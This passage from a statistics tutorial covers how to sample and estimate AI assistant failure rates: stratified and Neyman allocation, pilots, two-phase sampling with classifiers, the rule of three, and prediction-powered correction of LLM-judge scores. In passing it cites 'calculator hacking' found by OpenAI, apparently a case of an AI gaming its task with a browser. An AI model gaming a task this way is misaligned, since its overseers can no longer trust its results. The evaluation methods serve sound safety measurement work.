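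$$S^2 \approx \underbrace{\sum_h W_h S_h^2}_{\text{within strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_h W_h (p_h - p)^2}_{\text{between strata}}$$

The mean of a simple random sample of size $n$ has variance $S^2/n$, which includes variation both within and between strata. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum its population share of the sample, $n_h = nW_h$, and the variance is then only the within-stratum part divided by $n$. This removes the between-stratum part because the sample can no longer contain, for example, too many medical questions by chance.

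Suppose a newer version of the invented assistant has the same mix of use but now fails on 1% of casual chats (70% of use), 5% of coding tasks (25%) and 20% of medical questions (5%). The overall failure rate is 2.95%. The population variance is 0.0286, of which 0.0268 lies within strata and 0.0018 between them. Proportional allocation therefore cuts the variance by only 6.4% and the standard error by about 3%. The gain is small because knowing that a request is a casual chat does little to predict whether it will be among the 1% that fail. Strata that predicted every failure would remove all of the variance, which is why automated risk scores are an attractive basis for strata.

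### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation is not usually the most accurate. One more review in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by

$$\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

With 1,000 reviews in proportion to use, an extra medical review lowers the variance about 16 times as much as an extra chat review. The evaluator should therefore move reviews from chats to medical questions until the gains are equal. To find that point, minimise the sum of $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h$ while holding the total at $n$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

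$$-\frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}$$

*Neyman allocation*, from Neyman's 1934 paper, gives a stratum more of the sample if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, but *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that starting with one unit per stratum and always adding the next unit where the gain is largest produces the best whole-number allocation.

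The variance under Neyman allocation is $(\sum_h W_hS_h)^2/n$. It is lower than under proportional allocation by

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_h W_hS_h^2 - \Big(\sum_h W_hS_h\Big)^2\right]$$

The bracketed term is the variance of the standard deviations across strata. Proportional allocation therefore reduces variance when failure rates differ between strata, and Neyman allocation reduces it further when the standard deviations also differ. In the example, the second reduction is much larger, at 21% of the original variance.

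Reviews may also differ in cost. If one review in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the best allocation for a fixed budget is

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

Suppose a doctor has to grade the medical answers, and each of these reviews costs nine times as much as any other. Accounting for this cost reduces the medical share of the sample from 14% to 5%. The evaluator can then buy about 1,500 reviews for the price of the 1,000 that plain Neyman allocation would choose, and the overall standard error falls from 0.46 to 0.40 percentage points. However, the standard error of the medical estimate rises from 3.4 to 4.6 points.

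### One budget, four designs

With 1,000 reviews at equal cost, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Chats | Coding | Medical | Standard error, overall | Standard error, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 700 | about 250 | about 50 | 0.54 points | about 5.7 points |
| Proportional | 700 | 250 | 50 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Neyman | 483 | 378 | 139 | 0.46 | 3.4 |

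An evaluator who reports one number for the whole product should choose Neyman allocation, which is best for estimating the overall rate. A hospital considering the assistant should prefer equal allocation because it gives the best estimate of the medical rate. Otherwise, a standard error of 5.7 points on a medical rate of 20% gives an interval from about 9% to 31%.

Equal allocation also estimates the overall rate more precisely than proportional allocation here, but only because the smallest stratum has the most variable outcomes. If all three kinds of request had the same failure rate, the variance of the estimate would be 67% higher under equal allocation than under simple random sampling.

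Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that equal allocation can be less accurate than simple random sampling. They divided GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions into strata by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with the true Neyman allocation. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. The strata were very uneven in size, so equal allocation took most of its sample from strata that hardly affected the average.

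Some evaluators deliberately take equal samples from each stratum. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked an automated judge on 15 items from each of nine models, so that weak and strong models got equal scrutiny. The paper states that the agreement figures describe this balanced sample, not the benchmark's raw output.

Its reason for equal numbers is that they give comparably precise estimates for every stratum, but this is true only if outcomes vary about equally within each stratum. In the assistant example, 333 reviews per stratum give standard errors of 0.5 points for chats, 1.2 for coding and 2.2 for medical questions. Giving all three a standard error of 1.5 points would take 736 medical reviews and only 46 chat reviews, and would raise the overall standard error to 1.1 points.

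A minimum quota is often a better compromise. Morikawa and colleagues warn that minimising the error of one average can leave little of the budget for small or low-variance groups that matter for fairness or safety, and they recommend a minimum for each stratum. If the evaluator reserves 200 reviews for medical questions and divides the other 800 by Neyman's rule, the medical standard error falls from 3.4 to 2.8 points, while the overall standard error stays at 0.46 after rounding. The overall variance changes slowly near its minimum, so a moderate departure from the optimal allocation increases it only slightly.

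### Choosing strata for AI use

A useful stratifying variable is known for every unit in the frame before sampling and separates units with different failure rates. It may also be worth creating a stratum for a group that requires a separate estimate, such as medical users, even if doing so doesn't make the estimate of the overall average more accurate.

| Variable | Why failure rates may differ | Difficulty in using it |
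|---|---|---|
| User experience | New users may leave out details the system needs | A log covers one account on one provider, not the person's whole history |
| Language | Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others | Some conversations mix languages |
| Task | Some tasks are harder, or have stricter standards for a correct answer | Someone or something has to label each request |
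| Workflow | In a long chain of steps, an early mistake can spoil the later ones | One task may be spread over many log records |
| Tool access | Some failures require a tool, such as a browser or a code editor | The tools on offer may change from week to week |

For some failures, stratifying by tool access can save the most reviews. For example, the calculator hacking that OpenAI found requires a web browser, so its rate and standard deviation are both zero in conversations without one, and almost any review of those conversations would be wasted.

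The evaluator will often need an automated classifier to label tasks, since users do not label their own. Its mistakes do not bias the overall estimate, but they make stratification less effective at reducing variance. Choi and colleagues built strata from poorly calibrated confidence scores, and their estimates stayed unbiased because they sampled randomly within each stratum and knew the strata's sizes. Misclassification does more harm to the subgroup results. If the classifier sends half of the medical questions to the chat stratum, the "medical" failure rate describes only the questions it labelled medical.

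### Crossed strata and empty cells

Stratifying by all five variables at once would create 2,880 combinations, or cells, because there are three levels of experience, ten languages, eight tasks, four workflows and three levels of tool access. A sample of 1,000 would leave at least 1,880 cells empty. An evaluator can't compute the stratified mean if any cell is empty, and can't estimate the variance within a cell from a single review.

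The problem appears with far fewer than 2,880 cells. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided each of four task groups in a dataset of human preferences into ten strata by an automated judge's score. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of the 40 strata got only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a lower error.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that evaluators usually drop cells that are too small or merge them into a catch-all "other" category. Dropping them creates coverage error. Merging is safe for the overall estimate but can hide a badly served group among better-served ones. Merging cells that should have similar failure rates, such as two closely related languages, is better than merging cells that share only their small size.

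Some variables don't need their own quotas. The evaluator could stratify by task and tool access alone, sort the requests within each stratum by language and experience, and take every fiftieth one from a random starting point. This keeps the sample's mix of languages close to the population's without adding strata. The sample can be unrepresentative, though, if the sorted list has a pattern that repeats every fifty requests. Weighting after collection can also correct the mix on variables the design left out.

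These methods improve the estimate of the overall average but do not provide enough data on a particular small cell. If a regulator needs the failure rate for medical questions in Portuguese, the simplest solution is to make that cell its own stratum with a minimum sample size and merge the other cells into coarser strata. When many small cells need estimates, a statistical model can share information between them. The structured regression paper reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, but these estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how the groups resemble one another.

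### Gains measured on benchmarks

Researchers can test allocation rules on data that already has every label. They hide the labels, reveal some of them according to each rule, and compare the resulting estimate with the true average. They usually report the mean squared error. When the estimate is unbiased, this equals the variance, so a 20% reduction shrinks the standard error by only about 11%.

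Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested stratified sampling on image classifiers. They predicted how likely the classifier was to be right about each image and grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. Compared with simple random sampling, the reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. On the dataset with no reduction, the predictions for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped, so there was little variance between strata to remove.

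They recommended proportional allocation as the default. In theory, Neyman allocation is never worse than proportional allocation, but it needs the true standard deviations $S_h$, which nobody knows before grading. With estimates based on the classifier's confidence, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images the classifier was most confident about, and the classifier got a fair number of those wrong.

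#### Approximate Neyman allocation on language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, get their estimates of $S_h$ from a smaller, cheaper model:

1. The small model answers every question ten times.
2. The method measures how much the meaning of the ten answers varies. Questions with no variation form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata from low to high variation.
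3. In each stratum, it computes $p_h$, the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
4. It allocates labels in proportion to $W_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$, draws at random within strata, and computes the stratified mean.

The constant 0.75 limits how much sampling rates can differ between strata. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no stratum's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding.

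Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same accuracy, averaging 22.9% fewer. On one of them, MMLU-Redux, the researchers kept the strata fixed and compared allocation rules.

| Allocation | Mean squared error (simple random = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
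| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

These figures are averages over five label budgets. At 100 labels, the approximate rule had a lower error than the true Neyman allocation, 80.7% against 85.7%, which only simulation noise or rounding should produce. Differences of two or three points in the table may therefore not be meaningful. The number of strata affected the error about as much as the choice between some of the rules did. The error was 88.5% with two strata, 83.7% with five and 85.5% with eight.

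Liu, Zou and colleagues' test is a useful check because it covers more systems and a less cautious allocation rule. Human raters had judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten strata by an automated score and sampled 250 of the human labels. They compared proportional allocation with an allocation that treated the score itself as the probability that a human would judge the answer supported.

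The second rule lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. For the system whose error fell most, human raters agreed completely on the outcome within each of the five lowest-scoring strata, so those strata needed hardly any labels. For the system whose error rose most, scores in the top stratum were close to 1, but human raters approved only 77% of the answers. The rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five even though its outcomes varied a great deal.

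Overconfidence in the scores seems to be the main danger. When the researchers made the scores more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations, including some on other datasets. Making them less extreme lowered the error in 20. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation within score strata, which already cut the error by 7% to 38% in their eight preference configurations, compared with not using the scores.

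Sometimes the possible gain is modest even with good information. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a two-stratum example in which an automated judge rates every item and people check a sample. The judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and only 10% in the other, yet checking more items where the judge is poor saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews.

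### Small pilot samples

The other way to estimate $S_h$ is to run a *pilot*, a small first sample from each stratum. The simplest method inserts the pilot's standard deviations into Neyman's formula as if they were exact. This can work very badly when failures are rare.

Suppose the evaluator of the assistant starts with a pilot of 50 reviews of each kind of request. About 60% of such pilots will contain no failed chat, because $0.99^{50}$ is 0.605. In those pilots, the estimated standard deviation for chats is zero, so the formula assigns them no further reviews. The evaluator will then estimate the chat failure rate as 0%, and the overall estimate will average about 2.25% instead of 2.95%. The reported standard error will also be too small, because it will include no contribution from chats.

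Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied the problem for experiments, where the treatment and control groups act as two strata. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. The range is wider for outcomes with high kurtosis, where rare extreme values produce much of the variance. Rare failures are an extreme case, since a pass/fail outcome with a 1% failure rate has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

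Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated nine designs based on real field experiments. With a pilot of 30, using the pilot outcomes to allocate the rest of the sample led to an infinite average loss of precision in six of the designs, because a group whose pilot outcomes were all the same could get no further observations. In the other three, the average loss was as high as 72%. A balanced design that ignored the pilot lost at most 5.6%.

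Yamin's alternative computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and similar, so the allocation stays close to balanced and shifts only as evidence accumulates. In the simulations, this rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than the balanced design. Yamin also suggests a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ observations, or 100 out of 1,000. For rare failures, a pilot of that size may be too small to show any difference between strata, in which case the allocation stays balanced.

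#### Adaptive allocation

An evaluator can update the allocation as results arrive instead of relying on one pilot. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) points out that existing theory mostly shows that such methods approach Neyman allocation as the sample grows, but does not establish whether they beat uniform sampling at a realistic sample size.

Morikawa and colleagues' TS-Neyman starts with at least two reviews per stratum. For each stratum, it then draws a variance at random from those that are plausible given the results so far. The next review goes to the stratum where it would reduce the error most if the drawn variances were correct. A stratum with few reviews has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method will sometimes draw a high one and review that stratum again. This prevents it from abandoning a stratum whose first few reviews happened to vary little.

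They tested it on the mistakes of a classifier of online comments, using five strata, from the classifier's least confident decisions (31.2% wrong) to its most confident (2.1% wrong). The table shows the mean squared error relative to Neyman allocation with the true variances.

| Method | 100 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Pilot, then Neyman's formula | 1.32 | 15.7 |
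| Always the largest estimated gain | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.90 | 1.08 |

The two simpler methods do relatively worse as the budget grows. If the first few labels in a stratum show no mistakes, these methods take few more labels from it, so the error from that stratum stays the same while a better design keeps improving. In a separate test with continuous outcomes, starting with five observations per stratum instead of two removed most of the problem, but rare yes-or-no failures need far more than five.

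TS-Neyman assumes that each result arrives before the next choice, so it suits an automated test better than a panel of doctors. Fogliato and colleagues avoided sequential methods because evaluators usually hire annotators to label a batch all at once.

The method in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only two batches of runs. It treats each benchmark question as a stratum and sets how many times to run the model on it. After a short pilot, a statistical model combines the results from all the questions, so even a question with only successes gets a positive estimated variance. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, the method cut the estimate's variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 runs per question and 33.6% with 64. Using each question's pilot variance directly cut it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though the researchers had tuned that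 approach with hindsight. Knowing the true variances would have cut it by about 60%, so at small budgets the method missed most of the possible reduction.

Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones can bias the final estimate, because the pilot results influenced how many more units the evaluator drew. Choi and colleagues count the pilot units as known and use only the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum. This is unbiased, but it gives the pilot almost no weight when the stratum contains a million interactions. Shen and colleagues average the pilot and second-stage estimates, using a weight chosen before drawing either sample. This is also unbiased and makes better use of the pilot. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues on the 19 question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals from pooled labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

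## Estimating rare failures with the help of automated scores

Stratifying by task or tool helps little when failures are so rare that an ordinary sample contains none. If an assistant fails in a share $p$ of its conversations, the chance that $n$ random conversations include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

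After $n$ reviews with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result called the rule of three. This limit replaces the usual interval, which shrinks to 0% when a sample contains no failures. After 4,000 such reviews, the limit is 7.5 failures per 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about two thirds of samples this size will contain no failures, and from such a sample the evaluator can't distinguish that rate from one seven times as high. OpenAI's replays have a detection limit for the same reason.

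*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect, but advises first checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same caution applies to AI. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

### Two-phase sampling

*Two-phase sampling* measures every unit cheaply and a few units carefully. Psychiatric researchers use it because clinical interviews are expensive. *Feasibility and acceptability of a two-phase survey* describes the standard form, in which everyone completes a screening questionnaire and a random subsample then has a diagnostic interview. People's chance of being interviewed can depend on their questionnaire answers. In *Testing adults by questionnaire for social and communication disorders*, Brugha, Tyrer and colleagues (2020) used scores on two questionnaires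 to set each person's chance of an autism assessment.

For an AI system, the method has four steps:

1. An automated classifier scores every conversation in the log.
2. The evaluator sets each conversation's inclusion probability $\pi_k$ from its score, higher for riskier conversations but never zero.
3. People review the conversations drawn.
4. Each reviewed conversation counts with weight $1/\pi_k$, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

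As with strata built from a classifier's labels, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In this example, a log of 10 million conversations contains 1,000 failures, or 1 in 10,000. The classifier flags 1% of the conversations, or 100,000, and the evaluator can review 4,000 conversations in total. In the table, Neyman allocation divides these reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations.

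| Design | Flagged reviewed | Unflagged reviewed | Standard error, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 3,960 | 158% |
| Two-phase, 80% of failures flagged | 667 | 3,333 | 84% |
| Two-phase, 99% of failures flagged | 1,995 | 2,005 | 31% |

A simple random sample would need about 14,000 reviews to match the second row and about 100,000 to match the third. The classifier finds four failures in five, but a standard error of 84% is still too large for most purposes.

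### Why the missed failures dominate the error

In the 80% design, each reviewed conversation stands for 150 conversations if it came from the flagged group and 2,970 if it came from the unflagged group. The classifier missed 200 failures among the 9.9 million unflagged conversations. About 93% of samples will contain none of these failures, and their estimates will average 800, which is 20% too low. In the other 7%, a single missed failure adds 2,970 to the estimate, bringing it to nearly 3,800. The average over all samples is the correct total of 1,000, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

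The 20% of failures that the classifier misses therefore produce 83% of the variance. With the better classifier, the 1% it misses still produce half of the variance. The reported standard error can also be too small. When the unflagged sample contains no failures, the usual formula assigns it no variance and gives a standard error of roughly 34% of the true rate instead of 84%.

If an evaluator spent all 4,000 reviews on flagged conversations, the standard error would fall to about 14%, but the estimate would be 20% too low on average. In this example, the total error would still be smaller than with the unbiased design. However, the evaluator could not tell from these reviews whether the classifier misses 20% of failures or 80%.

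Some medical screening studies have the same weakness. McCarthy, Pink and colleagues (2026), in *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, reviewed 29 studies of a developmental condition caused by alcohol exposure before birth. In 26 of them, researchers first screened children for low height, low weight or a small head, then gave those they identified a fuller assessment. Counting all the other children as unaffected makes the estimated prevalence too low. Assessing a random subsample of them would remove this bias.

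If reviewers find no failures in 3,333 unflagged conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on missed failures at about 9 per 10,000 conversations, nine times the true overall rate. Lowering that limit to 1 per 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews with no failures.

Improving the classifier usually helps more than adding reviews. Raising the share of failures it flags from 80% to 99% improves the estimate's accuracy as much as increasing the number of reviews from 4,000 to about 29,000. Dividing the existing scores into three bands instead of two may also improve the estimate. If the next-riskiest 9% of conversations contain 19% of the failures, leaving 1% in the rest of the log, the standard error falls from 84% to 50%.

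### How strongly to favour high scores

For rare failures, the standard deviation in a stratum is close to the square root of its failure rate. Neyman allocation therefore sets each stratum's review rate in proportion to that square root. In the 80% design, failures are about 400 times as common among flagged conversations as among unflagged ones, so the best review rate is only about 20 times as high for flagged conversations.

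It is easy to go too far. If the evaluator reviews conversations in direct proportion to their risk, 3,200 of the 4,000 reviews go to flagged conversations. The sample will contain about 26 failures on average, compared with 0.4 in a simple random sample, yet the standard error will still be 158%. Substituting $n_h = nW_hp_h/p$ into the variance formula shows why:

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h}{n_h} = \sum_h \frac{W_h\,p}{n} = \frac{p}{n}$$

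This is the variance of a simple random sample. The larger number of failures makes the estimate for flagged conversations much more precise, but sampling the unflagged ones sparsely cancels the gain.

Finding more failures per review is therefore not evidence of a more accurate estimate. This matters for interpreting results from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which uses risk scores to measure how much of what people see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate each day what share of views went to violating content. An item with $C$ views and risk score $s$ enters the sample with probability proportional to

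$$C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every viewed item's sampling probability above zero. New items without a score get a substitute score, such as the day's median. The estimator then divides by the sampling probabilities.

Over a year of daily runs, scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so these factors don't show how much precision improved. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, which uses $\nu = \gamma = 1$, scores narrowed the intervals. With the published settings, they should be roughly half as wide. Sampling in direct proportion to the scores works there because the simulated scores are not true probabilities. Violating items score only about four times as high as harmless ones on average,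 so the design oversamples them moderately.

In production, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these policy areas. Dobi and colleagues calculate that this is enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. They call the underlying formula a best case because it assumes errors on different days are independent.

A language model assigns the labels, and people check a random subsample. When violations are rare, the model's false alarms can far outnumber them. If 1 item in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, the measured rate will average 10.9 per 10,000. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and that collecting more labels does not solve this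 by itself.

#### Generating failures instead of finding them

To estimate how often a model fails on prompts they supply, evaluators can steer how responses are generated as well as choose which ones to review. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) interrupt responses partway through, use the model's internal activity to judge which seem likely to end in failure, and shift computing effort towards those.

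*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead runs an amplified version of the target model that fails far more often. In one illustrative batch of 1,024 responses, 124 were failures. Each failure can then be weighted by the target model's probability of writing that response divided by the amplified model's probability of writing it. The resulting estimate of the target model's failure rate is unbiased if the amplified model can produce every failure the target model can. But, as in two-phase sampling, a few failures may account for most of the total weight, and the batch may miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces. The paper therefore uses this estimate only to check another one, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with amplification.

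### Correcting an automated average

Scores can also enter the estimate itself. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be an automated judge's verdict on interaction $i$ and $y_i$ the human verdict. The *difference estimator* averages the judge's verdicts over all $N$ interactions, then adds an estimate of the judge's average error from the human-reviewed sample $S$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{diff} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\pi_i}$$

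The second term is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator applied to the errors $y_i - \hat{y}_i$. Its expected value is the true average error, so when the two terms are added, the judge's verdicts cancel in expectation and the average human verdict remains. The combined estimator is unbiased even if the judge is always wrong, because the proof uses only the known inclusion probabilities. A bad judge makes the errors more variable, which widens the interval.

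*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a newer name for this kind of correction. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, note its close relatives in survey sampling and research on missing data. A refinement called PPI++ adds a number $\lambda$ that controls how far to trust the judge. With a simple random sample for human review, the estimate is

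$$\hat{\theta}_{\lambda} = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_{all} - \bar{\hat{y}}_S\right)$$

where $\bar{\hat{y}}_{all}$ and $\bar{\hat{y}}_S$ are the judge's averages over all interactions and over the reviewed sample. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the difference estimator. The best value is the covariance of the human and automated verdicts divided by the variance of the automated ones. The variance is then

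$$V = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)S_y^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $S_y^2$ is the variance of the human verdicts and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of verdict.

The grader from the background section catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. The true failure rate is 4.9%. If humans review 1,000 interactions chosen at random from a million, the options compare as follows.

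| Estimate | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, on every interaction | 6.8% | none from sampling |
| Human reviews alone | 4.9% | 0.68 points |
| Difference estimator ($\lambda = 1$) | 4.9% | 0.62 points |
| Best weight ($\lambda = 0.57$) | 4.9% | 0.51 points |

The difference estimator gains little because it gives the judge's flags full weight, and about 42% of them are wrong. With the best weight $\lambda$, about 560 reviews would give an estimate as accurate as 1,000 reviews without the judge. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$, and estimating it from the same reviews introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of reviews grows.

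Evaluators can also use the variance formula to plan how many human ratings to collect. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* considers a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones, 65 human ratings and 2,000 automated ones give the same accuracy. The study would still need at least $200 \times (1 - 0.7) = 60$ human ratings, however many automated ones it used. If the judge explains only 10% of the variation and the study would need 100 human ratings without it, doubling the automated ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. An evaluator who overestimates the judge's quality from a small pilot will collect too few human ratings.

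#### The stratified form

A judge may be reliable for some kinds of request and poor for others. The stratified form corrects each stratum separately and weights the results by population share:

$$\hat{\theta}_{strat} = \sum_h W_h\left[\bar{y}_{S_h} + \lambda_h\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_{h} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{S_h}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar{\hat{y}}_{h}$ is the judge's average over the whole stratum and $\bar{\hat{y}}_{S_h}$ is its average over the reviewed part. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) lets $\lambda_h$ differ between strata, so the estimate can give the judge's scores a lot of weight for questions with one clear answer and little weight for open-ended ones.

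Good strata for this purpose may differ from those in the previous section. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, show that with $\lambda = 1$, strata help when the judge's average *error* differs between them, whether or not the outcomes do. If a judge is too harsh on Portuguese answers and too lenient on English ones, stratifying by language helps even if answers in both languages fail equally often. For the same reason, the best allocation has more human reviews in strata where the judge's errors vary most.

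When each stratum or task has only a few human labels, the correction becomes the main source of error. Emmenegger and colleagues use other tasks to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ratings, convert the scores accordingly, and then correct them with labels from the current task. If the learned relationship fits the current task poorly, the estimate is less precise but still valid. They prove that, in large samples, this method beats PPI++ only if the relationship between scores and ratings is curved.

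### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

When failures are rare, automated scores help much more in choosing which conversations to review than in correcting an estimate from a random sample. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 1% of conversations and catches 80% of failures. With 4,000 random reviews, the best correction reduces the standard error only from 158.1% to 157.6% of the true rate. The plain difference estimator raises it to nearly 1,600%, because over 99% of the flags are false alarms. Using the same flags to choose which 4,000 conversations to review reduces the standard error to 84%.

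Correction can't then improve on the 84%, because the classifier's verdict doesn't vary within the flagged group or within the unflagged group, and so adds no information within either. A score with many levels leaves some information within each stratum, but less as the strata become narrower.

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this overlap on eight combinations of preference data and automated judge. A fitted correction alone reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38%, and score strata alone reduced it by 7% to 38%. When they divided each group of items into ten score strata, adding the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, removed at most another 3.5%. On the 19 question-answering systems, it removed at most 5.3%. A realistic correction, fitted separately within each stratum from the sampled labels, raised the error on the preference data by 3% to 9%.

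The choice of comparison can make a complicated method look better than it is. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested RobustASI, a published method that uses a pilot and automated scores to choose individual items for human review, on 19 systems. It had lower error than a version of itself that chose items uniformly on 18 of them, but lower error than plain proportional sampling within score strata on only four.

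Reducing the error in each system's estimate also doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, the score-based allocation reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems but lowered the chance of correctly identifying the best one from 99.1% to 97.2%.

### When the human labels are not a random sample

PPI's central assumption is that whether an item gets a human label does not depend on either the human or the automated verdict (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*). Labeling probabilities can also differ between items, as long as they are known and the formula divides by them. If they are unknown, the correction can be biased, as Kawano and colleagues warned after their experiment on PRISM.

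Suppose people complain about bad answers, so real failures are three times as likely as other answers to reach a human reviewer. The reviewed sample then contains too many of the failures the judge missed, and these nearly cancel out its false alarms. The judge's average error appears close to zero, so the corrected failure rate is 6.9%, no better than the judge's own 6.8%.

If reviewers see only the answers that the judge flagged, the average error is −42 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is an impossible −35%. Reweighting can't fix this, because the unflagged answers had no chance of review.

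Such selection can be hard to spot in an existing dataset. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined a test set for a dictionary that scores online text for signs of grievance. Half of its 2,000 items had high dictionary scores. The other half were labelled "random", but every one of them had scored close to zero. Human annotators still found at least slight signs of grievance or a related trait in 228 of those 1,000 items, although the signs were moderate or strong in only 27. Across the whole set, 34% of items showed at least slight signs, but this is not an estimate of the rate in any real population, because the even split between high and low scores was a design choice. Estimating a population rate from the two halves would require knowing each item's probability of being included in the set.

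### Reusing a judge's error rates

An older correction starts from the judge's error rates. If the judge catches a share $q_1$ of failures and correctly passes a share $q_0$ of good answers, and it flags a share $\hat{p}$ of everything, the Rogan-Gladen estimator is

$$\hat{\theta}_{RG} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the invented grader, this is $(0.068 - 0.03)/0.77$, or 4.9%. The estimator also works in the complaints example, because a higher chance of review for all failures does not change the share of them that the judge catches. It stops working if people complain mainly about obvious failures, which the judge also catches more easily.

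This method uses labels less efficiently than PPI, which Chen and colleagues prove has lower variance in large samples. With 1,000 random human reviews, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the invented grader would have a standard error of about 0.77 points, larger than the 0.68 from using the human reviews alone.

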